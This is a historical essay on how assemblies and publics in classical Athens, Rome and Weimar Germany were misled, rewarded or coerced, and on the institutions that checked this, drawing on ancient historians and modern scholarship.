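Once secure in power, Peisistratus lent money to the poor so that they could live by farming. According to Aristotle (16), he wanted them scattered across the countryside instead of gathered in the city, and too comfortable and busy to want to take part in politics or have time for it. He also sent judges round the villages so that farmers with disputes could stay at home. The policy made people less willing to oppose him and less able to coordinate, and it helped to pay for itself, because he took a tenth of all produce. Aristotle was writing two centuries later and could only guess at Peisistratus's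 motives, and revenue alone might explain the loans.

In return, the farmers got credit, peace and mild government, and later generations called the period a golden age. They could not know that his sons would rule more harshly. A Spartan army ended the tyranny in 510 BC, with some Athenian help. About two years later the Spartan king Cleomenes, whom Herodotus thought harder to fool than the Athenians, returned with a small force and tried to hand the city to three hundred men. This time the Council resisted, and the people gathered and besieged him on the Acropolis until he agreed to leave on the third day (20). Cleisthenes, a popular leader, then returned from exile and founded the democracy.

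### Mytilene: a sentence reversed overnight

In 428 BC, during the war with Sparta, the allied city of Mytilene revolted against Athens, and it surrendered the following year. The furious assembly voted to kill every adult man in the city and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. The next day many citizens were horrified at what they had done, and the authorities allowed a second debate (Thucydides, 3.36-49, trans. Richard Crawley, Standard Ebooks).

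Cleon, who had carried the first motion, told the citizens that they treated speeches as shows and trusted clever words over facts they had seen for themselves. He hinted that anyone who disagreed with him had taken a bribe. Diodotus replied that such accusations do damage, because when the public suspects every speaker, even the best adviser has to lie to be believed. He added that speakers had to answer for their advice, while the voters who took it answered to nobody. He opposed the death sentence by appealing to Athenian interests rather than to pity. The common people of Mytilene, he argued, had given up the city as soon as they had weapons, and if Athens killed them anyway, commoners in the next rebel city would fight to the end beside their oligarchs.

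Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first. Its rowers ate at their oars and slept in turns, and they arrived just after the commander had read the original order.

Anger explains the first vote better than deception does, since nobody seems to have told the assembly anything false about the revolt. The speakers in the second debate were less accurate. Cleon claimed that all the Mytileneans had attacked Athens. Diodotus was closer to the truth, though he simplified it. In Thucydides' narrative, the armed commoners demanded food and threatened to make terms with Athens, and the frightened government surrendered before they could.

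*Federalist* 63 relied on delay to correct this kind of error, and here one night was enough to correct part of it. The assembly still executed more than a thousand men whom it held responsible. It also divided most of the island's farmland into 3,000 plots and assigned 2,700 of them to Athenians, who collected a yearly rent of two minae on each, or ninety talents in all.

### Egesta's borrowed silver

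The Sicilian city of Egesta, at war with a neighbour, asked Athens for a fleet and offered to pay for it. The assembly sent envoys to see whether the money existed. The Egestaeans showed them a temple's silver bowls, ladles and censers, which were worth much less than they appeared. They also invited the ships' crews to private banquets, where each host presented gold and silver cups as his own. Thucydides explains (6.46) that the hosts were using mostly the same cups, some of them borrowed from nearby towns. The sailors went home talking of the riches they had seen, but their reports were not independent, because most were based on the same cups.

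In the spring of 415 BC the envoys returned from Egesta with sixty talents of silver (a month's pay for sixty ships) and a report that Thucydides calls enticing but untrue (6.8). The assembly voted to send the ships. When the fleet reached Italy, the generals learned that Egesta could produce only thirty talents more.

The borrowed silver only partly explains the vote. Thucydides writes that most Athenians did not know how large Sicily was or how many people lived there (6.1). Five days after the vote Nicias, one of the commanders, asked the assembly to reconsider, and warned that the Sicilian exiles who wanted Athenian help had good reason to lie convincingly. His rival Alcibiades, who wanted the command, spoke for the expedition. Nicias then described the enormous force it would need, hoping to frighten people off, but they concluded that a force of that size would make it safe. According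 to the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (6.24), ordinary soldiers looked forward to wages now and to conquests that would fund their pay for ever. The few who disliked the plan kept their hands down for fear of seeming unpatriotic, so none of them could see how many others had doubts.

Athens lost almost the entire force in 413 BC, but the lie about the money may not have caused the disaster. Thucydides (2.65) blames the original decision less than the quarrelling politicians at home who failed to support the troops afterwards. He also reports (8.1) that the Athenians turned on the speakers who had urged the expedition, as if they had not voted for it themselves. Diodotus had complained of the same behaviour.

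### The generals of Arginusae

In 406 BC an Athenian fleet defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands, but many Athenian sailors drowned because nobody rescued them from the wrecks. The fullest account of what followed is by the Athenian historian Xenophon (*Hellenica* 1.7). The generals said that a storm had made rescue impossible, and at a first assembly they were winning the argument when it grew too dark to count hands. A family festival took place before the next meeting. Xenophon claims that Theramenes, one of the captains ordered to pick up the survivors, arranged for men to attend that meeting in mourning and pose as relatives of the dead. That detail is doubtful, since the battle had left many real mourners.

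Callixeinus then proposed a single vote on all eight generals. A citizen named Euryptolemus and some others tried to prosecute him for making an unlawful proposal. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people doing what they wished, and a speaker threatened to have the objectors judged along with the generals, so they dropped the prosecution. Some of the presiding officers refused to put the motion to a vote, but after threats all of them except Socrates agreed. Euryptolemus then proposed separate trials instead, and his motion won at first. After an objection, the assembly voted again and condemned all eight. The six who had come back to Athens were executed.

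Not long afterwards the people regretted it and voted to prosecute those who had deceived them, including Callixeinus. He escaped before his trial, returned years later under an amnesty, and starved to death, hated by everyone. Aristotle covers the affair in one sentence (34), where he says there were ten generals and blames speakers who had stirred up the people's anger.

The people of Mytilene survived because the Athenians changed their minds in time to stop the killing. After Arginusae, the Athenians regretted their decision only once the generals were dead, and the delay before the vote had probably made matters worse by giving the accusers days to organise.

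### The coups of 411 and 404 BC

After the Sicilian disaster, Sparta had Persian money and Athens was running out of its own. Peisander, an envoy from the Athenian fleet, told the assembly that the Persian king would pay for the war if Athens recalled the exiled Alcibiades and gave up its present form of democracy. Thucydides (8.53-54) writes that Peisander asked each objector in turn what other hope the city had. None had an answer, and the people gave way, partly because they expected to change the constitution back later. Aristotle agrees that hope of a Persian alliance persuaded the majority (29).

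The talks with Persia failed before the final vote in 411 BC, but the conspirators went ahead, by then relying on fear. Thucydides (8.65-66) describes how they murdered a popular leader and other opponents, and nobody looked for the killers. People overestimated the size of the conspiracy and were afraid to confide in neighbours who might belong to it. A committee then abolished prosecutions for unlawful proposals and set the death penalty for anyone who brought such a prosecution (29). The new rulers, a council of four hundred, promised to share power with five thousand citizens, but the five thousand existed only in name (32).

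The Four Hundred lasted about four months. The fleet's sailors, stationed at Samos, rejected the new government and chose their own commanders, and Athens could not fight the war without the fleet. When the Four Hundred lost Euboea, the island that supplied much of the city's food, the Athenians deposed them and gave power to citizens who could afford their own armour. Full democracy returned soon afterwards.

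Athens lost the war in 404 BC, and the Spartan commander Lysander backed a second oligarchy. According to Aristotle, the assembly voted for it out of "sheer intimidation" (34). The new rulers, known as the Thirty, first destroyed the professional accusers, who made money from lawsuits. Athenians were pleased and credited them with the best of motives (35). The Thirty then killed at least fifteen hundred people, disarmed everyone outside a list of three thousand and brought in a Spartan garrison of about seven hundred. Exiles led by Thrasybulus seized a fort in the hills, then a position near the harbour, and defeated the Thirty in battle. Most of the people went over to the exiles, but they might still have lost if the Spartan king Pausanias had not chosen to arrange a settlement.

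The people were misled at the start of both coups, but the oligarchs also relied on murder and, in 404, on foreign soldiers. The people's leverage came from the fleet and, later, from the exiles' weapons. David Teegarden argues in *Death to Tyrants!* (2014) that the people had also become better at coordinating. After the first coup, the citizens swore a public oath to kill anyone who overthrew the democracy, so each man had reason to expect that others would join him. Some historians doubt that the surviving text of this oath is genuine.

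The restored democrats declared an amnesty for all but the leading oligarchs and their chief officials. They even used public money to repay what the Thirty had borrowed from Sparta, although the treaty made the oligarchs' side responsible for that debt (40).

### Checks on leaders and on the assembly

Most of what historians know about how these checks worked comes from the second half of Aristotle's account, which describes the fourth century. The simplest check was the audit. At the end of his term, every official submitted his accounts to ten auditors chosen by lot, who took them to a court. A man convicted of embezzlement or bribery repaid ten times the sum (54). For three days after the court cleared an official, anyone could still bring a charge against him by giving it in writing to an examiner who sat in public during market hours (48). Officials also faced a vote ten times a year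 on whether they were doing their jobs properly (43). Politicians used audits against their rivals too, and Pericles first made his name by prosecuting the general Cimon at Cimon's audit (27).

The Athenians chose the Council, most civilian officials and the juries by lot, but not the military commanders. A councillor could serve only twice in his life, and one man held the keys to the treasuries and the state seal for a night and a day (44, 62). Jurors learned their court only on the day of the trial, from a lettered counter drawn from a vase, and a second draw decided which magistrate would preside (64-66). If a panel of 500 came from a pool of 6,000, a rich defendant would have had to bribe about 3,000 men to buy a majority in advance. Aristotle approved of large juries for this reason (41).

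Ostracism let Athenians remove a man before he had done anything wrong. Once a year the assembly decided whether to hold an ostracism. If it did, each voter scratched a name on a piece of broken pottery. If at least 6,000 people voted, the man named most often had to leave Attica for ten years but kept his property. (Ancient writers disagree about whether the 6,000 was a total or the number needed against one man.) Aristotle says the Athenians adopted ostracism because Peisistratus had used his standing as a popular leader and general to make himself tyrant (22). For three years they expelled friends of the tyrants, then anyone who seemed too powerful.

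Ostracism required no proof, so it suited a danger that grows in small steps, but rivals could also exploit it. Oscar Broneer, who excavated a well beside the Acropolis in 1937, found about 190 sherds bearing the name of the statesman Themistocles in only fourteen handwritings, presumably prepared to hand out to voters. Nicias and Alcibiades were the likely targets of the last known ostracism, around 416 BC, but according to Plutarch they combined their supporters to expel a third man.

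Athenians could correct the assembly's mistakes through the *graphe paranomon*, a prosecution for an unlawful proposal. Any citizen could charge the proposer of a decree with breaking the law, even after the assembly had passed it. A jury then gave both sides equal time, measured by water-clock, and could cancel the decree and fine the proposer. This let the public reconsider a decision in a calmer setting, but it also meant that only the proposer was punished for a bad one. The conspirators of 411 evidently thought the procedure dangerous, since they abolished it before making any other substantial change. But nothing forced the assembly to respect it, and the crowd at the Arginusae trial shouted it down.

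After 403 BC the Athenians separated laws from decrees. In *On the Mysteries*, the orator Andocides quotes the new rule that no decree of the Council or the assembly was to override a law. The assembly could still pass decrees on particular matters by a show of hands. To change a general law, it had to refer the proposal, after public display, to a body of lawmakers called the *nomothetai*. Elected advocates defended the existing law. Historians disagree about who served as *nomothetai*. A citizen could also prosecute the proposer of a new law as harmful to the state (59). A single frightened meeting could therefore no longer lawfully abolish the constitution, as the meeting of 411 had done.

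### Ober's case, and the case against it

Almost all the writers who recorded these episodes were critics of democracy. The Athenians had exiled Thucydides for a military failure, Xenophon probably served in the Thirty's cavalry, and two of Plato's relatives held power under the Thirty. Thucydides also admits that he based his speeches partly on what he thought the occasion called for, so some of Cleon's contempt for the assembly may be Thucydides' own. These writers had much more reason to report the assembly's worst days than its routine successes, such as a harbour tax that worked, so any credit they give the people deserves more weight. Aristotle, who thought little of most popular leaders after Pericles, says that the people generally come to hate those who have deceived them (28), and he calls the people's conduct after the civil war admirable (40).

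In *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008), the American historian Josiah Ober therefore compares Athens's performance with that of other Greek cities, using measures such as coins found in buried hoards and mentions in Greek literature. Athens ranks ahead of them, and it recovered in the fourth century after losing its empire. He argues that its institutions were unusually good at gathering what scattered individuals knew, coordinating people's actions and recording what worked.

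The Council is his main example. Each tribe sent fifty men, drawn from the city, the coast and the interior, who worked together closely while their tribe was on duty. A farmer might sit beside a shipbuilder or a man who leased a silver mine, and learn whom to trust on which subject. Men who cared about their standing had a reason to share what they knew. After their year, they took home what they had learned, and new men replaced them. With 500 places a year and a limit of two terms, at least 7,500 men must have served in any thirty years, out of perhaps 30,000 citizens.

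One objection is that Athens had other advantages. It had silver mines, a fine harbour and a large slave population, and in the fifth century tribute from its allies helped to support more than twenty thousand people (24). The city's recovery in the fourth century, after it lost this tribute, is a fair answer to that part of the objection, but Athens still had the mines and the slaves. Loren Samons, in *What's Wrong with Democracy?* (2004), judges the record itself much more harshly, treating the city's aggressive wars and its public payments to citizens as warnings about popular rule.

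The Sicilian expedition poses another problem for Ober. A council of Athenians could pool what its members knew about Attic olives or warship timber, but most of what the city knew about Egesta's treasury came from an inspection that lasted a few days. Athens had sent fleets to Sicily in the 420s, however, so thousands of its rowers had seen the island. Either Thucydides exaggerates the voters' ignorance, or the assembly failed to use what the rowers knew.

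Mytilene, Sicily, Arginusae and both coups came before the reforms of 403 BC. From then until 322, when Macedon defeated Athens and imposed an oligarchy, no faction inside the city overthrew the democracy. The new rules may have helped, though memories of the Thirty would have discouraged oligarchs anyway. The rules did not prevent every bad verdict. In 399 a jury chosen by lot heard both sides under the usual time limits and sentenced Socrates to death.

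## Rome: grain, games and the end of popular voting

Male citizens of the Roman Republic elected their magistrates and voted directly on laws. Between 49 BC, when Julius Caesar started a civil war, and AD 14, they lost control of elections to the emperors and the Senate, the council of former magistrates. People who quote Juvenal often suppose that bread and games explain this loss. If so, the Romans should first have grown used to gifts and then given up their votes to get more, and enough dates and sums survive to check whether they did.

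### What the voters had to lose

Roman assemblies counted votes by group. The assembly that elected the two consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, had 193 groups sorted by wealth. The cavalry class and the richest property class held 88 of these groups, so they needed only nine more for a majority, while citizens without property all shared one group. A second assembly, which passed most laws, gave one vote to each of 35 districts. Citizens had to come to Rome to vote in either assembly, and they could vote only on what the presiding magistrate put to them.

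Historians disagree about how much power this gave ordinary Romans. In *The Crowd in Rome in the Late Republic* (1998), Fergus Millar pointed out that only the people could pass a law. Ambitious men therefore had to persuade whoever turned up in the Forum, the city's main square, and Pompey and Caesar got major military commands this way. Henrik Mouritsen replied in *Plebs and Politics in the Late Roman Republic* (2001) that very few people turned up. The census of 70 BC counted about 910,000 adult male citizens. If the voting space held 30,000, about 97% of citizens could not have voted on any given day. Mouritsen thinks those who came were mostly well-off enough to miss a day's work, and they rarely rejected a bill.

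If he is right, most Romans had little to lose, so it is less surprising that they lost it with little protest. But candidates spent fortunes on bribes, which would have been pointless if votes had not mattered. Votes decided which rich man won, even if they gave the poor little say in what he did in office.

### Free grain under the Republic

In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus, one of the ten tribunes who protected the commoners, passed a law that let citizens in Rome buy a monthly ration of wheat at a low fixed price. Conservative landowners fought it. The dictator Sulla ended the subsidy about forty years later, but it returned in the 70s BC for perhaps 40,000 men. In 62 BC Cato the Younger, a strict conservative, persuaded the Senate to extend it because he feared Caesar's popularity with the poor. The tribune Clodius made the grain free in 58 BC, and by 46 BC about 320,000 men were receiving it.

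Romans therefore had cheap or free grain for most of the last seventy-five years of competitive elections, largely because they voted and politicians who wanted their support kept offering more.

After winning the civil war, Caesar cut back both free grain and the people's power to choose magistrates. He reduced the number of grain recipients from 320,000 to 150,000, according to Suetonius's biography, *The Life of Julius Caesar* (37–44). Some of the people he removed had probably left Rome, since he settled 80,000 citizens in colonies overseas. He also took the right to name half of the magistrates below the rank of consul, and sent each district a short note commending his candidates. He dissolved all but the oldest guilds, which made it harder for the poor to organise because Clodius had recruited many of his supporters through such clubs.

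Caesar gave each citizen 400 sesterces, with some grain and oil, and tenants in cheap lodgings paid no rent for a year. But he gave each veteran foot-soldier 24,000 sesterces, sixty times as much.

His heir Octavian, who became the first emperor and took the name Augustus in 27 BC, spent his money similarly. *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus* (15) lists six cash gifts to the people of Rome and records that a little over 200,000 men were receiving public grain in 2 BC. A man who collected all six gifts would have received 1,980 sesterces over about forty years, roughly two years' pay for an ordinary soldier. The monthly grain ration fed about two people, so a man with a family still had to earn a living. Based on the lowest numbers of recipients Augustus gives, the cash gifts cost about 500 million sesterces. *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus* also records about 860 million for veterans' land,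 and *Augustus' Finances*, a table of his spending, adds 400 million in grants to discharged soldiers.

The grain went only to residents of the capital. The census of 28 BC counted more than four million citizens, and most of them lost their political rights without receiving any grain.

### Who paid for the games

Under the Republic, the magistrates who ran public festivals received a treasury grant and added money themselves, much of it borrowed, in the hope that grateful voters would elect them to higher office. Rich families also put on gladiator fights, officially to honour their dead. In 63 BC a law forbade anyone to give such a fight within two years of standing for office, which suggests that the practice did win votes. Up to this point, Polybius's picture of rich men corrupting the people fits quite well.

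Augustus restricted this competition. According to Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (Loeb translation, 1917), in 22 BC he put the praetors, the magistrates ranked below the consuls, in charge of all the festivals. He paid them from the treasury and forbade any of them to outspend the others. They needed the Senate's consent to hold gladiator fights, and could do so at most twice a year, with no more than 120 fighters. Augustus claimed that about ten thousand men fought in the eight shows he himself gave, an average of more than a thousand per show.

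He treated other favours in the same way. A magistrate named Egnatius Rufus had become popular by fighting fires with his own slaves, and in 22 BC Augustus gave the officials responsible for fires 600 slaves at public expense. Rufus tried to stand for consul in 19 BC, but the presiding consul refused to accept his candidacy, and the government executed him for conspiracy soon afterwards.

When several politicians compete for the public's favour, the public can demand a lot and switch its support to whoever provides it. Augustus left Romans with one major benefactor. They still enjoyed the shows, but they could no longer vote for a rival who offered better ones.

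### How the elections ended

Armies were the main reason Rome's voters lost their power. In 47 BC, while Caesar was abroad, a tribune promised to cancel debts and rents. The Senate had Caesar's deputy fill the city with soldiers, and the crowd put up barricades in response (Cassius Dio, 42.32). After Caesar's murder in 44 BC, Octavian marched on Rome at nineteen and forced his way into the consulship. He, Mark Antony and a third commander then had an assembly grant them supreme power, published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and chose magistrates years in advance. When a rival's fleet cut off the city's grain, a hungry crowd stoned Octavian in the Forum. Antony's soldiers rescued him and killed many of the protesters. But Octavian and Antony afterwards made a temporary peace with the rival.

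Tacitus writes in *The Annals* (A. S. Kline's translation, 2017) that Augustus won over the army with gifts, the people with cheap grain and everyone with peace (1.2). His boldest opponents had died in battle or in the proscriptions, and the remaining nobles were growing rich by obeying him. When he died in AD 14, few living people had seen the Republic (1.3). Tacitus, a senator writing a century later, disliked emperors, yet grain is only one part of his explanation. Peace was probably more valuable than grain, since the civil wars had lasted on and off for nearly twenty years.

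Augustus restored elections in a limited form, with penalties for bribery. On election day he paid a thousand sesterces to each member of his own two districts, so that they would not expect money from the candidates (Suetonius, *Augustus* 40). This was more than twice his usual gift to the people, so candidates evidently still had reason to buy votes.

In 22 BC a flood, a plague and a famine struck Rome. Augustus had given up the consulship the year before, and people blamed the disasters on this. A crowd shut the senators in their meeting place and threatened to burn it down unless they voted to make him dictator. The crowd then went to Augustus and begged him to accept. He agreed to manage the grain supply, but refused the dictatorship and tore his clothes when he could not calm the people in any other way (Cassius Dio, 54.1).

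This crowd acted together easily, and it used its strength to offer one man more power. That supports Plato's fear better than anything in Juvenal does. The crowd acted on a false belief, though not necessarily one that anyone had planted. But people were also starving, and it made some sense to turn to the man who controlled Egypt's grain. Dio remarks that Augustus already had more power than any dictator and wanted to avoid the hatred that the title would arouse, so the crowd was mostly offering him a title.

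Voters had not lost interest in elections either. They rioted over the election of a consul in 21 BC and again in 19 BC, when people died (54.6, 54.10). Dio took the first riot as proof that the Romans could no longer sustain a democracy. But both times, voters had kept one consulship open for Augustus, and the fighting began after he declined it. In 19 BC he ended the dispute by appointing a consul himself.

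From AD 5 a panel of senators and wealthy citizens preselected candidates, and the assembly normally followed its choice. When Tiberius succeeded Augustus in AD 14, the Senate took over the election of praetors. By then the emperor was already choosing the most important candidates, and the voting districts decided only a few places. The people complained only in "idle murmurs", while the senators were pleased that they no longer had to pay for votes (Tacitus, 1.15).

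In the same year, a crowd rioted because an actor refused to perform for the official fee. The riot continued until the tribunes convened the Senate that same day to ask permission to spend more (Cassius Dio, 56.47). This is the best evidence for Juvenal's low opinion of the Romans, who gave up what remained of their popular elections but rioted over an actor's pay. However, a riot that could get an actor paid within a day could not restore free elections against an emperor with guards in the city and legions on the frontier.

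Soldiers had more leverage. That autumn three legions on the Danube mutinied over pay and length of service, and Tiberius sent his own son to deal with them. These men were as easy to deceive as any assembly. A soldier named Vibulenus accused their general of murdering his brother, and they nearly killed the general before they learned that Vibulenus had never had a brother (1.22-23). Tiberius's son eventually executed the ringleaders, but only after going to the camp and hearing the soldiers' demands.

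Caligula gave elections back to the people in AD 38 and took them away within about two years. According to Dio (59.20), voters had grown careless after so long without real business to conduct, and the candidates usually arranged for elections to be uncontested. Tocqueville later feared that citizens could lose practice in a similar way.

### Protests at the races

Peisistratus had tried to keep Athenian farmers scattered across the countryside, but Roman emperors regularly gathered perhaps 150,000 people in the Circus Maximus, the chariot-racing stadium, and often sat in full view of them. Everyone knew the date of the races and could hear how many others shared a complaint. Spectators could also shout anonymously, although this did not always protect them. When some jeered at a charioteer he favoured, the emperor Caracalla ordered his guards to kill the culprits. The guards could not tell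 who had shouted, so they seized anyone they could catch and killed or robbed them (Herodian, 4.6).

The Jewish historian Josephus, who lived in Rome, writes in *Antiquities of the Jews* (19.24-27) that crowds used to petition emperors at the races and that emperors usually granted what they asked. Around the beginning of AD 41, the crowd begged Caligula to reduce taxes. He had soldiers seize those who were shouting and kill them on the spot, and many died before the rest fell silent. Suetonius, in *Caligula*, says that the emperor had spent all his money and turned to confiscation and new taxes, so the people were paying for his generosity, as they do under Plato's tyrant.

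The protest failed, but it strengthened the resolve of Chaerea, an officer of the guard who was already plotting against Caligula. Chaerea had been collecting the doubled taxes slowly because he pitied the people who owed them, and Caligula had mocked him for it. Soon after the protest, Chaerea and the other plotters killed the emperor during games at the palace.

Josephus is inconsistent about how the public reacted to Caligula's death. He writes that shows, gladiators and gifts of meat had won over the women and the young, who did not want to believe the news. Later he describes people going home full of joy because they had recovered their democracy. He then says the people were glad when the guards chose Caligula's uncle Claudius as emperor, because they saw emperors as a protection against greedy senators and hoped Claudius would prevent a civil war. These may have been different groups.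 The desire for protection against senators had little to do with gifts, and it resembles the reason Acemoglu and colleagues give for voters dismantling checks on a president, which is to restrain a rich elite. The guards, whose choice settled the matter, expected Claudius to reward them.

A crowd had more success against Cleander, a former slave who had become chamberlain to the emperor Commodus. *Marco Aurelio Cleandro* (Sánchez Alguacil, 2022) dates his death to AD 190. Cleander sold governorships and seats in the Senate, and once appointed 25 consuls for a single year, but people rose against him only when there was a famine. Herodian (1.12), a third-century historian, blames Cleander for the famine and says he had bought up grain to win over the people and the army by giving it out later. Dio, who sat in the Senate under Commodus, says the official in charge of the grain supply deliberately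 worsened the shortage so that people would blame Cleander.

At the races, a group of children ran onto the track chanting insults, and the spectators joined in. The crowd then marched to the villa outside the city where Commodus was staying, cheering him and cursing his chamberlain, Cleander. Soldiers killed some of the marchers but could not turn the rest back. Commodus was frightened, had Cleander beheaded and sent the head out on a spear, and the fighting stopped (Herodian, 1.13). Herodian's account is not fully independent of Dio's, because he used Dio's history and reshaped it, as Chrysanthou (2020) discusses in *Herodian and Cassius Dio*.

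If Dio is right, a deceived crowd removed a corrupt minister partly because of a shortage that another official had engineered. The crowd asked for nothing that would have weakened Commodus. This kind of protest sometimes worked because an emperor could give up a minister, a tax or a prisoner and still be emperor. Commodus ruled until the end of 192, when his guard commander, chamberlain and mistress had him murdered.

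### What the games did to politics

In *Bread and Circuses* (1976), the French historian Paul Veyne argues that rich men gave games to display their rank, and emperors to display their majesty and their regard for the people of Rome. He denied that the games were a device for keeping people out of politics, and he did not think apathy needed a special explanation, since most people in most societies leave government to others. This is a good argument against the idea of a plan to stupefy the public, but it is less informative about the games' effects, because they could distract people whatever the giver intended. Augustus certainly thought about the political effects of games when he restricted them, though he seems to have feared a popular rival.

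Zvi Yavetz argued in *Plebs and Princeps* (1969) that the common people were a real force whose favour emperors wanted, and that they cared about an emperor's manner as well as his gifts. They had resented Caesar for reading letters during the games, so Augustus took care to watch. Yet Tiberius ruled for 23 years without such favour. He gave almost no shows, and the people hated him enough to celebrate his death. But he kept the grain coming, so his reign doesn't show that an emperor could also neglect food.

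By late antiquity the racing fans belonged to organised groups, chiefly the Blues and the Greens. Alan Cameron argued in *Circus Factions* (1976) that these were supporters' clubs rather than the political or religious parties earlier scholars had taken them for, and that much of their violence was hooliganism. Their rivalry suited the emperor, since people who fought each other were less likely to unite against him.

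The Blues and Greens did unite in Constantinople, the eastern capital, in January 532. The city prefect had sentenced several rioters to hang, but the scaffold broke, and one Blue and one Green survived. At the next races both groups asked the emperor Justinian to pardon the two men, and he would not answer. They joined forces, shouting "Nika" ("conquer"), and burned much of the city centre. They demanded the removal of three officials, including John the Cappadocian, who was in charge of taxes, and Justinian dismissed all three.

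The crowd then proclaimed a new emperor in the Hippodrome, the city's racecourse. According to some accounts, Justinian's treasurer, Narses, bribed some Blues to abandon the Greens, much as the ruler in Weingast's game pays one group to desert the other. Justinian's generals led their troops into the Hippodrome, and the contemporary historian Procopius wrote that they killed more than thirty thousand people. John the Cappadocian was back in office before the end of the year.

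## Germany, 1928-1934: radio, public works and the fall of the Weimar Republic

Election returns survive for thousands of towns in the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Germans founded after the First World War. Records of radio transmitters, Hitler's travels and the routes of the first motorways also survive. Economists and political scientists have used these sources to estimate how much propaganda and public works helped the Nazis, whereas historians of Athens and Rome can only guess how many people a speech or a handout won over.

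Germans aged twenty or over could vote for the president and the Reichstag, the national parliament. The president appointed the chancellor and could dissolve the Reichstag. Under Article 48 of the constitution, he could also rule by emergency decree, but the Reichstag could cancel his decrees by vote.

### From 2.6% of the vote to one-party rule

| Reichstag election | Nazi votes | Nazi share | Nazi seats | Communist share |
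|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 0.8 million | 2.6% | 12 of 491 | 10.6% |
| September 1930 | 6.4 million | 18.3% | 107 of 577 | 13.1% |
| July 1932 | 13.7 million | 37.3% | 230 of 608 | 14.3% |
| November 1932 | 11.7 million | 33.1% | 196 of 584 | 16.9% |
| March 1933 | 17.3 million | 43.9% | 288 of 647 | 12.3% |

The 1930 election came two years early. The last government with a parliamentary majority had broken up that March over unemployment insurance, and President Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal of 82, had appointed Heinrich Brüning as chancellor. Brüning put his budget into force by emergency decree. When the Reichstag cancelled the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, and in the election that followed the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. Brüning then governed by decree for almost two years, cutting spending and raising taxes while unemployment climbed to about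 six million.

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021) that the Nazis did better in districts where these cuts and tax rises were harsher. King and colleagues (2008) describe the Nazi surge as ordinary retrospective voting, in which people judge a government by how things have gone under it. The unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis gained more from people who had work but still suffered in the slump, such as small farmers and shopkeepers. These voters supported the opposition when things went badly, as Lippmann thought the public could.

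They could also have known what this opposition intended. In September 1930 Hitler told a court in Leipzig that he would take power legally and then reshape the state as he saw fit. In a campaign speech in July 1932 he said he aimed to sweep thirty parties out of Germany. Few voters can have foreseen the war or the murder of Europe's Jews, but he hadn't hidden his plan to end competitive elections.

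Hindenburg beat Hitler in the presidential runoff of April 1932, by 53% to 37%, and refused in August to make him chancellor. In the November parliamentary election the Nazis lost two million votes and 34 seats, and the party was short of money. Franz von Papen, one of Brüning's successors, then persuaded Hindenburg that conservatives could control Hitler in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933.

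On 27 February a fire gutted the Reichstag, and police arrested a Dutch communist inside it. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree, with no end date, that suspended freedom of speech, press and assembly and allowed detention without trial. Police and Nazi storm troopers arrested thousands of Communists. The Communist Party stayed on the ballot in March and won 81 seats, but the government kept all its deputies from taking their seats. Even in these conditions the Nazis won less than half the vote and needed their nationalist allies' 8% for a majority.

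The Enabling Act of 23 March 1933 let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. It needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94 while storm troopers stood in the chamber. All 94 votes against came from Social Democrats, and the party's other 26 deputies were in custody, in hiding or otherwise absent.

Shutting out the Communists did not by itself decide the result. If all 81 of them and all 120 Social Democrats had voted no, the act would still have received about 69% of the votes, more than the two-thirds it needed. The Catholic Centre Party, with just over seventy deputies, mattered more. If it had voted no with the 94 Social Democrats who attended, the act would still have passed with about 69%, but with all 120 Social Democrats there, it would have fallen just short, at about 66%. A joint boycott by the Centre and the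 Social Democrats could have prevented a quorum, so the Nazis first changed the rules to count deputies absent without permission as present. The Centre's deputies voted yes, partly because Hitler had promised to respect the Church's rights and partly out of fear.

In 1920 a general strike helped defeat a military coup in Berlin within days. When the Communists called for another general strike on the day Hitler became chancellor, few people joined. With six million unemployed, employers could easily replace strikers. The Communists had also spent years calling the Social Democrats "social fascists", so neither party's supporters could count on the other's. Social Democratic leaders told their members to wait until Hitler broke the constitution.

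This was a reasonable plan for coordination, since Weingast's model also relies on everyone being able to see when a ruler crosses a limit. But Hitler had become chancellor lawfully, and the fire decree cited Article 48. By the time everyone could see what was happening, storm troopers had occupied the trade unions' offices and much of the left's leadership was in prison or abroad. In July the government made the Nazi party the only legal party.

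### What radio and speeches did to the vote

The German state controlled radio throughout this period. Under the republic, political broadcasts mostly favoured the government, and the Nazis had very little access. Papen tightened state control in 1932, so when Hitler took office months later, he inherited a national propaganda service.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this change of control to measure radio's effect. Because political opinions may have influenced who bought a radio, they compared places by signal strength rather than comparing owners with non-owners. They predicted the signal strength from the position and power of the transmitters and the hills in between. After the republic introduced pro-government political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio. In the campaign of early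 1933, when the broadcasts had become pro-Nazi, radio raised the Nazi vote.

A few weeks of one-sided pro-Nazi broadcasting changed some votes. But the Nazis had already won 37% of the vote despite hostile radio coverage, and they gained control of radio when Hitler became chancellor.

Adena and colleagues also studied later broadcasts against Jews. These increased denunciations and other antisemitic acts most where antisemitism had historically been strong, and reduced them where it had been weak. Listeners' existing beliefs therefore affected whether they accepted the message, and a public that hears a single broadcaster does not necessarily believe it. But this result concerns hostility to Jews rather than votes, so it doesn't establish that the 1933 election broadcasts worked the same way.

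Before 1933, Hitler reached the public mainly at rallies. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, traced 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They treated a county as exposed if its centre lay within ten kilometres of a speech. They matched each exposed county with an unexposed one that Hitler had been about equally likely to visit, based on size, past Nazi vote, party organisation, distance from an airfield and other features. They then compared how the vote changed in the two counties.

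Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of eligible voters. Before the 1930 election, Hitler's visits reduced turnout by 2.4 percentage points, apparently lowering the Communist vote without raising the Nazi vote. Selb and Munzert suggest that violence around the rallies kept opponents at home. Bigger audiences and repeated visits made no clear difference.

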